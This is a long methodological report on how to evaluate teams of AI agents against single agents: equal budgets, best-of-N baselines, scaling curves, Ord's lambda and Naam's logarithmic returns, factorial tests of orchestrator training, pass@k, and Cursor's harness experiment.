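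The table shows six of the tasks. In four of them, agents write a program that labels the points in a network (Graph Node Classification), fill in missing steps in a computer-checked proof (Carleson Formalization), find the source of groundwater pollution (Borden Source Inversion), or find a good arrangement of rectangles (Ad Placement Optimization). In the other two, KDA Chunk Forward and Kimi-Linear Decode, they write fast processor code. Higher scores are better on every task.

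| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Carleson Formalization | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Borden Source Inversion | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| KDA Chunk Forward | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

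With ten agents in total, one team beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks, and teams scored 10% higher on average. With 100 agents, ten teams beat 100 independent agents on 10 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The teams gained most on tasks where a single agent rarely makes much progress, such as the proof task. On Kimi-Linear Decode, where almost every attempt fails completely, the agents had little to share and the teams did worse than the independent agents.

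On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran a team of 100 agents, the ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also scored below the best of 100 independent agents. The researchers ran the largest teams only once or twice per task. A better forum might have helped these teams, because each member's list of forum posts showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread ones.

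A simple statistical model explains why small teams can win. Suppose the scores of individual runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of their spread. The expected best of *N* runs is then

μ + σ · *a*_N,

where *a*_N is the expected highest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. One hundred independent agents get the largest bonus from selection, but they start from a low mean. A single team of 100 gets no bonus at all, because there is nothing to select from. Ten teams have a higher mean than individual agents and still collect more than half of the bonus for 100 draws, if the spread is the same.

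On Graph Node Classification, individual agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten had 79.0 and 8.5. The model therefore predicts

- 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7 for the best of 100 agents
- 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1 for the best of ten teams.

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Under the model, if single agents' and teams' scores had the same spread, a team of ten would need a mean score 0.97 standard deviations higher to be worth using with a budget of 100 agents. On this task, the team's mean was higher by 2.3 times the standard deviation of single agents' scores.

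The predictions are much worse when scores don't follow a bell curve.

| Task | Best of 100 agents, predicted | Measured | Best of ten teams, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 81.7 | 81.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| KDA Chunk Forward | 15.5 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 106.9 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.8 |

On KDA Chunk Forward, many individual agents scored just below 12 and none scored much higher, but a bell curve has no such limit. On Ad Placement Optimization, a number of failed runs made the spread of scores very large. Because the model assumes a bell curve, this spread also raises the high scores it predicts, and its prediction exceeds the task's maximum of 100. The model correctly predicted whether teams or independent agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It is useful for planning how many runs to do, but an evaluator should calculate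 the final baseline from the actual scores.

The 27% is less certain because each task had only about ten teams, so the score for ten teams is close to the highest single result, with almost no averaging. At 50 agents, five teams beat the best of 50 independent agents on 11 of 12 tasks. This advantage is somewhat better supported because it averages over many groups of five teams.

The budgets also match in agent-hours but not in tokens. Depending on the task, a team member used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as an independent agent. This difference has a limited effect because the best-of-*N* score rises slowly with *N*. On Graph Node Classification, doubling the number of independent agents to 200 would raise their predicted best from 81.7 to only about 84.5, still well below the teams' score. But on tasks where the teams led by 1% or 2%, unequal token use could account for the whole lead.

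Teams had a smaller advantage with a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams won at every budget on three tasks and tied on three. Independent agents led by about a point on the proof task, and on the remaining task they led until both groups reached the maximum score. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) also reports mixed results for groups of four. With equal spending, communicating agents led independent ones by 13% on one programming problem and were slightly behind on another.

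### Managed teams and longer sessions

Wang and colleagues also tested teams of ten in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigned all the work. The other nine waited for instructions, reported only to the orchestrator and never saw each other's findings. On the three tasks with results, these orchestrated teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On Borden Source Inversion, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5.

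Wang and colleagues attribute this to the manager being a bottleneck, since workers had to wait for it and could share discoveries only through it. Testing an orchestrator only against a single agent would not show whether the same agents might do better with a shared forum. But the manager was an ordinary model following a prompt, with no special training in delegation. The tasks also required agents to keep improving one solution, which doesn't split naturally into parts. A trained orchestrator might do better, particularly on work with clearly separate parts, and a flat team with the same budget would be a good baseline for testing this.

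Evaluators can also give one agent as many agent-hours as a team by letting it work longer. On Graph Node Classification, Wang and colleagues compared one agent working for 12 hours with two agents working for six hours each.

| Use of 12 agent-hours | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| Team of two for 6 hours | 57.4 |
| Best of two independent agents for 6 hours | 57.6 |

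The two-agent team scored higher than the single agent, but the better of two independent agents did as well as the team, so the gain came from having a second attempt rather than from working together. A single agent gained little from more time, as its average score was already 52.0 after six hours. The researchers took these six-hour figures from the midpoint of 12-hour runs, and an agent that knew it had only six hours might have paced itself differently.

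It is unclear whether talking helps pairs of agents at larger budgets. At 120 agent-hours, the best of ten teams of two scored 75.5, while the best of 20 independent six-hour agents scored 71.4. But there were only ten teams, and the normal model predicts the opposite order, with 69.8 for the teams and 71.6 for the independent agents.

### Equal access to the task

A comparison with equal budgets can still be unfair if the systems are allowed to work on different things. Anthropic's search for security flaws shows how much this can distort a result. In that search, 45 coordinated agents found 266 flaws and independent agents found 21, so on those totals alone the coordinated group looks nearly 13 times as productive.

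The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate over its 27 million tokens. With the 6.5 million tokens that the independent agents used, it would have found about 64 flaws, three times the 21 that they found. The independent agents were restricted to the core code, and counting only the group's flaws there reduces the estimate to about 32, or one and a half times as many. Because 21 is a small count, chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

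The experiment can't show how much of the group's gain came from coordination, because the group could choose where to search and the independent agents could not. That freedom may be an advantage of the group, whose members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but the experimenters could have given it to the independent agents too. A fair test would give both groups the same projects, the same instructions about where to look and the same 27 million tokens. It should also report the overlap, because only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed, so the two methods together found more flaws than either did alone.

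Access to the verifier can be unequal in the same way. On several of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent could submit a solution for scoring only once every two minutes. A team of ten can therefore get up to 300 scores in an hour, while a single agent can get up to 30. Ten independent agents can also make 300 submissions, so best-of-*N* is a fair baseline here, but comparing the team with one agent over the same hour is unfair. If scores guide the search, an evaluator should record the number of submissions along with the tokens and the time.

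## Measuring what each additional agent contributes

A comparison at equal budgets shows whether a team of one size is worth using, but not how much the tenth or hundredth agent adds. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same tasks with several team sizes, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Each size is about three times the one before, so five sizes cover a hundredfold range.

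### Running one model at five team sizes

The evaluator keeps the model, tools, instructions and per-agent limits the same at every team size. The harness saves the solution at regular points during each run and the verifier grades the saved copies, so each run produces a curve of scores. For Claude Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, Anthropic graded the work after every 100,000 tokens. The agents should not see these grades, because the feedback would help them. The evaluator then plots the scores against elapsed time and, separately, against total cost.

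Elapsed time depends partly on how busy the hardware is, so Anthropic calculated it instead of timing the runs. The calculation divided the tokens each agent read and wrote by fixed speeds, then added the time the tools took to run. This makes different harnesses comparable but leaves out any wait for hardware, which could be long when 100 agents run at once.

Running each of the five team sizes once takes 144 agents, 100 of them in the largest team. Evaluators therefore tend to run small teams many times and the largest only once or twice, as Wang and colleagues did. This makes the score for 100 agents the least certain point on the curve, although it matters most for predicting how larger teams would perform.

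The cost plot should also include a single agent that thinks for longer, since that is another way to spend the same money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tests GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, with and without subagents, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that raising reasoning effort is worth considering as an alternative.

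### Curves that meet and curves that stay apart

The single agent's score curve eventually meets the team's if the extra agents only make the work faster, but stays below it, however long the runs last, if they improve the final result. The invented scores below show one team of each kind.

| Hours | One agent | Team A (faster) | Team B (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| 8 | 55 | 68 | 75 |
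| 32 | 68 | 70 | 85 |
| 128 | 70 | 70 | 88 |

Team A reaches every score four times as fast as the single agent. It leads by 25 points after two hours, but the single agent has caught up by 128 hours. Team B also leads by 25 points after two hours and is still 18 points ahead at the end. An evaluator who stopped every run at two hours could not tell the teams apart, and might report Team A's speed as an ability that the single agent lacks.

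The remedy is to continue the runs until the single agent's score stops rising. Plotting time on a logarithmic scale also helps, because a constant speed-up then shifts the whole curve left by the same distance. Even then, curves can meet for reasons unrelated to the agents' abilities. Two systems that both reach a test's maximum score will look equal, and so may two systems that both run out of tokens.

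Comparing only finished runs doesn't show whether a team scores higher because of teamwork or because it does more work. Samway and colleagues found that teams led by OpenAI's Sol scored higher on ProgramBench than Sol did alone, but the teams were slower and more expensive. Runs took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent's when the lead agent waited for its four or five workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when it kept working alongside them. The single agent made 19 to 22 tool calls before it finished, while the teams made at least 44. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to make the single agent keep working after it would normally finish.

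### Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on 166 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, leaving out those where even the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. A team of three peers reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent and stayed ahead for most of the run, but every setup levelled off at about the same score near the end. An orchestrator that kept working alongside its subagents was faster than the single agent and slower than the team of peers. The multi-agent setups saved time but used more tokens.

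Each member of the team had a limit of a million tokens and could not summarise its history to make room, so the curves may have levelled off because the agents ran out of tokens rather than because Opus 4.8 had reached the limit of its ability. The gain may therefore not be in speed alone, as it appears to be.

On BrowseComp, a team of five agents scored 85.4% and a single agent 84.3%, and the team took a fifth of the time. A fivefold speed-up from five agents would mean that they wasted no effort, which is hard to believe. The results by difficulty are more plausible. Anthropic sorted the 1,266 questions by how often ten earlier Claude variants had answered them correctly. The team saved no time on questions that the variants always got right, and its median speed-up was about 3 on those they got right less than half the time. The slowest questions contribute most to the average time, so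 the average exaggerates what a typical user would gain. The token limits probably also increased the measured speed-up. The single agent could use 10 million tokens one after another and each team member only 1 million, so a hopeless search could end much sooner in the team.

Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of 1 to 100 agents on tasks lasting 24 hours. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, reports that scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns. According to Understanding AI, the step from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and later steps much smaller ones. The 100-agent team's lead after two hours was temporary, like Team A's in the table. After 24 hours without pausing, a team of 100 has used 2,400 agent-hours, ten times as many as a team of ten, for a similar score.

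Ten agents' lead over one is harder to interpret because a single agent has done only 24 agent-hours of work when the run ends, an amount that a team of ten does in 2.4 hours. The single agent might close the gap if it could continue for several days.

### Small teams that stayed ahead

The best evidence of curves that stay apart comes from a 17 September 2026 paper by Park and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. They tested flat teams of at most five agents, so their results cover only the first few agents.

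On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, researchers ran 64 single agents and 20 teams of each size on each of 25 games. A team of three matched 13 independent agents, and a team of five matched 33. The contribution per member therefore rose with team size, from 4.3 independent agents to 6.6. Most of this advantage came from a few games, since teams of five completed only four of the 25. Teams got further than the best of five independent agents on 18 games and less far on seven.

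Only teams finished the game LP85, but they had more actions available than a single agent. Park and colleagues therefore gave a single agent as many actions as the whole team. Its success rate was at most 10% on every level of LP85, while the teams finished the game in 65% of attempts. On a second game, SB26, the teams finished 15% of the time, the best of five independent agents finished about 8% of the time, and the single agent with extra actions never finished. The researchers also divided one agent's allowance among a team of five. These teams never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and did worse than one agent with the same total. On these two games, a single agent with extra actions could not match a team, but working as a team did not help when the agents had too few actions to explore.

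In another task, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the previous record was 0.894.

| Model and time limit | Single agents | Best score | Teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 60 | 0.883 | 20 teams of three | 0.945 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 12 | 0.891 | 2 teams of four | 0.910 |
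| Claude Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 12 | 0.893 | 2 teams of four | 0.922 |

In the three-hour comparison, both sides had 180 agent-hours. Both curves reached about 0.82 in the first hour, and the team pulled away after 1.6 hours. In the 72-hour runs, the single agents had more agent-hours in total than the teams, yet none matched the old record. But each score comes from the best run, so luck has a large effect. The best Sonnet team scored 0.035 lower with 72 hours than with three, probably because there were only two long team runs. That drop is larger than the team's 0.019 lead over the single agents.

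Stopping early can also hide a gain. In a third task, agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After half an hour, the independent agents had programs of under 15,000 bytes, while the program from a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents was still about 75,000 bytes. The team caught up after an hour and beat the best human solution, of 2,461 bytes, after about 20 hours. At 96 hours, the team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents.

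Park and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of shared progress. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent needs 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, and another needs 8 and 2. Each would take 10 hours alone. If they share results, both can start the second stage after 1 hour, and they finish after 3. In general, if agent *i* needs a time *X*ᵢⱼ for stage *j* of *m* stages, then

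time for the best independent agent = minimum over *i* of (*X*ᵢ₁ + ... + *X*ᵢₘ)

time for the team = (minimum over *i* of *X*ᵢ₁) + ... + (minimum over *i* of *X*ᵢₘ).

The second time cannot be longer than the first. The model assumes that agents take no time to check each stage and copy each other's results. If a task has only one checkable stage, the two times are equal, which fits the lack of any gain over independent attempts on Terminal-Bench.

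Under the same model, a large gain in speed can easily look like a new ability. If a task has ten stages that each take a lone agent ten hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, a single agent needs 100 hours on average and a team of five needs 20. With a 40-hour limit, the team finishes 99.5% of the time and the best of five independent agents only 4%. Without the limit, any of those agents would eventually finish. Speed alone could also explain the packing results, and perhaps LP85, so even a three-day lead does not prove that a single agent could never catch up.

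### Ord's estimate of λ

Economists who study human teams have a parameter for how much extra workers get in each other's way. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied it to AI agents, as Understanding AI reports. If one agent does one unit of work per hour, then

work per hour of *N* agents = *N*^λ.

λ describes how much additional agents contribute, and economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. Ten agents do ten times as much work as one when λ = 1, but no more than one when λ = 0. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, close to economists' estimates for people.

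| Agents | Work at λ = 0.5 | Added by the last agent | Work at λ = 0.7 | Added by the last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.18 |

One hundred agents therefore do the work of 10 perfectly efficient ones at λ = 0.5, and of about 25 at λ = 0.7. A job that takes one agent 100 hours would take them 10 or 4 hours, respectively. It would also use 1,000 or 400 agent-hours instead of 100, so the customer would pay ten or four times as much.

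An evaluator can estimate λ from the elapsed-time curves, by measuring how much sooner a team reaches a fixed score:

λ = log(speed-up) / log(*N*).

Opus 4.8's 1.8-fold speed-up with three agents on ProgramBench gives a λ of 0.54. The threefold speed-up with five agents on hard BrowseComp questions gives 0.68, and the easiest questions, where the team saved no time, give 0. The first two values fall within Ord's range, but the third shows that λ depends on the task as well as the model. Anyone who reports λ should name the tasks and the range of team sizes used to measure it. If part of the work can't be divided, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up, and a λ measured between one and ten agents will be too high for teams of 100.

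### Naam's case for logarithmic returns

The parameter λ describes how much work a team does, whereas a benchmark measures how good the result is. Naam argues that extra agents improve the quality of the result much less than they increase the amount of work. When output follows a power law, doubling it takes 4 times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2 and 1,024 times as many at 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed number of points. In the worst case, which Naam calls sub-logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

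Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains on harder problems. The Opus 5.5 results fit the sub-logarithmic case, since going from 10 agents to 100 added much less than going from one to 10. But any score with a maximum has to flatten as it approaches that maximum, so a curve that flattens at 95% may only show that the test is too easy. A curve that flattens at 40% is much better evidence for Naam's view.

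Naam mainly disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. One model of this, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast (an exponent of about 1.4). Naam counters that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about teams, because using more tokens doesn't necessarily mean running more agents in parallel, and a shortage of hardware may have limited the experiments.

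Ord and Naam can both be right, because the amount of work can follow Ord's power law while the score follows Naam's logarithm. Suppose that ten times as much work adds 10 points to a score. With λ = 0.5, ten times as many agents do 3.2 times as much work, which adds only 5 points. Running the same agents for ten times as long would add twice as many points as using ten times as many agents.

These measurements may also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI suggests that λ could rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate. It adds that AI research consists largely of long tasks with checkable progress, the kind where Park and colleagues found that teams help most. Naam accepts that better ways of dividing problems could help, but suspects that the structure of machine-learning problems may itself set the limit. If so, training could reduce wasted effort such as duplicate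 work, but could not make sequential steps parallel. Measuring λ on the same tasks before and after training a model in teamwork would show how much training can raise it.

### From 100 agents to a million

A test with 1 to 100 agents covers a factor of 100, and reaching a million agents means extrapolating by another factor of 10,000. Small differences between curves become very large over that range. The table compares the curves for two values of λ with a third, invented curve that levels off.

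| Work per hour of *N* agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N*^0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| *N*^0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 16,000 |
| *N*^0.5 / (1 + *N*^0.5 / 100) | 3.1 | 9.1 | 91 |

Up to 100 agents, the first and third curves differ by less than 10%, a gap that one or two runs of the largest team could easily miss, but at a million agents they differ by a factor of 11. A curve that levels off is a realistic possibility. According to *Avalon-M1*, Qian and colleagues (2025) organised more than a thousand agents into networks and found logistic growth, which rises steeply and then flattens.

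A team of a million agents would also have to work differently. If 100 agents each write a 100-token note, the notes total 10,000 tokens and every agent can read them all. A million such notes total 100 million tokens, 100 times what fits in a million-token context window. The agents would need summaries, subgroups or several layers of managers, and a test with 100 agents is little evidence of how well those would work. Sharing can fail with far fewer than a million agents, since Wang and colleagues' single large teams already did worse with 100 agents than with 64.

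Extrapolation can also underestimate what additional agents would contribute, because a task that keeps 100 agents busy may be too small for a million, and a larger project could have room for them. The Navier–Stokes run, with about 10,000 agents, doesn't help to choose between the curves because OpenAI ran no smaller teams for comparison. The same uncertainty applies to Naam's extension of the experimental curves to a billion agents, and Naam expects to revise the conclusion as better data arrive.

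Evaluators can test a curve before extending it to much larger teams. They can fit it to the results for 1 to 30 agents and record its predicted score for 100 agents before running that team. If the prediction is wrong for a team about three times as large as any used in the fit, they have no reason to trust the curve for one 10,000 times larger still.

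## Separating the effects of training, model and harness

A trained orchestrator may score higher than its predecessor because it learned to delegate, because training improved its general ability, or because its harness improved. Comparing a team with a single agent can't separate these explanations if both run the same trained model. The evaluator also has to test the model from before training.

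### Training with and without subagents

The cleanest test runs one model before and after delegation training, each time with and without the ability to start subagents. All four systems get the same tasks, tools and total budget, and the two that can start subagents direct identical ones. This is called a factorial experiment because it tests every combination of the two changes. The scores below are invented.

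| | Alone | With subagents | Gain from subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| After training | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| Gain from training | 8 | 22 | |

The interaction is the part of the gain that training adds only when the model is allowed to delegate:

interaction = (70 − 48) − (58 − 50) = 22 − 8 = 14.

A developer could announce a rise from 50 to 70. Training adds 8 points even when the model works alone, giving subagents to a model that uses them badly subtracts 2, and the interaction between training and subagents adds 14. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI published only the equivalent of the "After training" row.

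An interaction can be large because training made the model worse at working alone. If the model had scored 44 alone instead of 58, the interaction would be 28, even though the team would still score 70. Developers should therefore publish all four scores.

Scores near the maximum can also mislead. Suppose the untrained model scores 50 alone and 80 with subagents, and the trained model scores 80 and 94. Subagents add 30 points before training and 14 after, so the interaction is −16 points, as if training had made subagents less useful. But subagents multiply the odds of success by about four in both cases, from 1:1 to 4:1 and from 4:1 to about 16:1. Using tasks of medium difficulty avoids most of this problem.

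The experiment needs many tasks because the interaction combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 100 tasks and one run of each system, the margin of error in the first example is about 19 points, so an interaction of 14 could be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the margin is about 10 points.

### AOrchestra before and after training

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide half of such an experiment in *AORCHESTRA*. Their orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or submit a final answer, and it chooses each subagent's instructions, context, tools and model. They used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the orchestrator and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash for the subagents. They then used supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, to train Qwen to imitate about 2,000 runs in which Gemini 3 Flash had been the orchestrator.

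| System | GAIA accuracy (%) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 49.1 | $0.07 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B directing Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0 | $0.36 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B directing Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash directing Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | $0.79 |

Training raised accuracy by 11.5 points, or 19 of the 165 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 22 points. This is fairly good evidence that the trained system is better. It doesn't show how much of the gain depends on delegation, because there are no scores for Qwen3-8B working alone. Ruan and colleagues could not have measured them in this harness, since the orchestrator has no tools to do the work itself. As a guess, much of the gain may well depend on delegation, because learning to hand out tasks probably did little for Qwen's own research skills.

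The budgets were not equal either. The trained orchestrator made 56% more attempts and cost nearly twice as much per task. Ruan and colleagues see this as a sign of greater persistence on complex tasks, but some of the gain may come from delegating more rather than better. Extra attempts alone can help a lot on these tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash worked alone, at least one of three attempts was right on 66.1% of tasks, at a total cost of about $0.21. That figure is an upper limit on what repetition could achieve, because a user couldn't tell which attempt was right without the answer key.

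Changing the instructions can have effects of a similar size. In a test on 50 GAIA tasks, Ruan and colleagues changed only the context that subagents received. The system solved 48 tasks when the orchestrator selected the relevant history, 43 when it passed on none and 42 when it passed on everything. In another test, an optimising model rewrote the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, a gain of five tasks, and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57, with no change to any model's weights. If a developer rewrites the prompt while training the model, the improvement measured from before to after training will include the effect of the new prompt.

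### New abilities or better reliability

Even if training caused a gain, the model may only have become more reliable at something it could already do. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. It equals the success rate of best-of-N with a perfect verifier. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate is

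pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With ten attempts, two successes and *k* = 5,

pass@5 = 1 − C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78.

Computing 1 − 0.8^5 from the observed success rate of 20% gives only 0.67. Unlike the formula, which is unbiased, this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

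Evaluators then compare the trained and untrained models as *k* grows. Suppose the untrained model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained model in 60%. With 256 attempts, each has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once. If the two models' scores converge at large *k*, training mainly improved reliability. If the trained model stays ahead, it can probably solve problems that the untrained one can't solve in any practical number of attempts.

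In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models led at small *k* on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but untrained models overtook them at larger *k*. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The model had become better at finding its usual solutions but had lost some rare ones.

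Lucky guesses could explain part of this in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than before, so some kinds of training can take a model past its original limit.

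Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the untrained one, and suggested that interaction with an environment over many turns might also help. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the replies. *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. Other researchers think that apparent gains come from recombining existing skills or strengthening habits the model already had.

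Agents that use tools interact in this way, so the results for them are more relevant to orchestrators. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 problems in three groups. The model could not search on the mathematics problems. The comparison questions needed two independent searches, and the bridge questions needed a second search that depended on the first.

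| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities on tasks with sequential searches. On bridge questions, the trained model was slightly worse at the first attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, and pulled ahead only as *k* increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. But the evidence is weak, because even if training made no difference, six changed results would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Six results also changed on mathematics problems, although the training had nothing to do with mathematics. The gain was the same on the comparison questions, so the table doesn't support an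 effect specific to sequential tasks.

The contrast with imitation is stronger. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model on worked solutions to the same 200 training problems. On the bridge questions, the copy trained by reinforcement solved nine problems that the copy trained by imitation never solved, and the reverse was true of one problem. This is a reason for caution about training orchestrators by imitation first, as developers often do, although the quality of the examples probably matters a lot.

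Zhu and colleagues provided broader evidence in November 2026. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of interactive task, and the trained models stayed ahead up to *k* = 128. The lead depended on how many turns the agent had. The table gives pass@8 for the 8-billion-parameter model with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them.

| Task | Untrained, quarter | Trained, quarter | Untrained, all | Trained, all |
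|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all four tasks. These figures are for one common training method, and two others gave mixed results at the short limit. When the researchers varied the number of turns during training, the trained model also beat the untrained one at the short limit and kept its advantage at the long one. Evaluators should therefore test a trained orchestrator at several step limits, especially because Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator under a limit on critical steps.

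The pattern seems to arise because training improved recovery from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations mid-task. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake ones. After the researchers inserted an error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Recovery takes extra turns, so it helps little when an agent has almost none left. The inserted errors were artificial, such as a random wrong move, and an agent may find its own mistakes harder to notice.

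Long tasks also make it harder to tell new abilities from better reliability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the untrained model gets through each one 80% of the time, either by avoiding errors or by repairing them. It finishes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is almost zero. A trained model that gets through each step 95% of the time finishes 7.7% of attempts, so its pass@128 is almost one. On a one-step problem with the same success rates, both models would have a pass@*k* of almost one at large *k*. This may explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities on single-turn problems while Zhu and colleagues saw them in agents.

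For the factorial experiment, this means running each of the four systems many times and reporting pass@k as well as the average score.

### Changing the harness and keeping the models

In July 2026, the programming tools company Cursor reported an experiment in which it changed the harness and kept the models the same. Wilson Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes two versions of Cursor's system, in which planner agents divide a task and worker agents carry out the parts. Both versions had to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual, without access to the internet, the original program or its source code. Cursor scored the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers are known, and didn't tell the agents about this test.

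Cursor tried four combinations of planner and worker models. GPT-5.5 filled both roles in one combination, and Grok 4.5 filled both in another. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned, and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work.

| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly after four hours, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
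| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents make incompatible changes to the same file. Under the old harness, the Grok 4.5 agents saved changes about 70 times as fast as under the new one, but they spent much of their effort undoing each other's work. The old run also produced three separate packages for handling database queries, because planners didn't know what other planners were building. Cursor paused this run before it reached two hours, so its conflicts accumulated in less than half the time the new run took.

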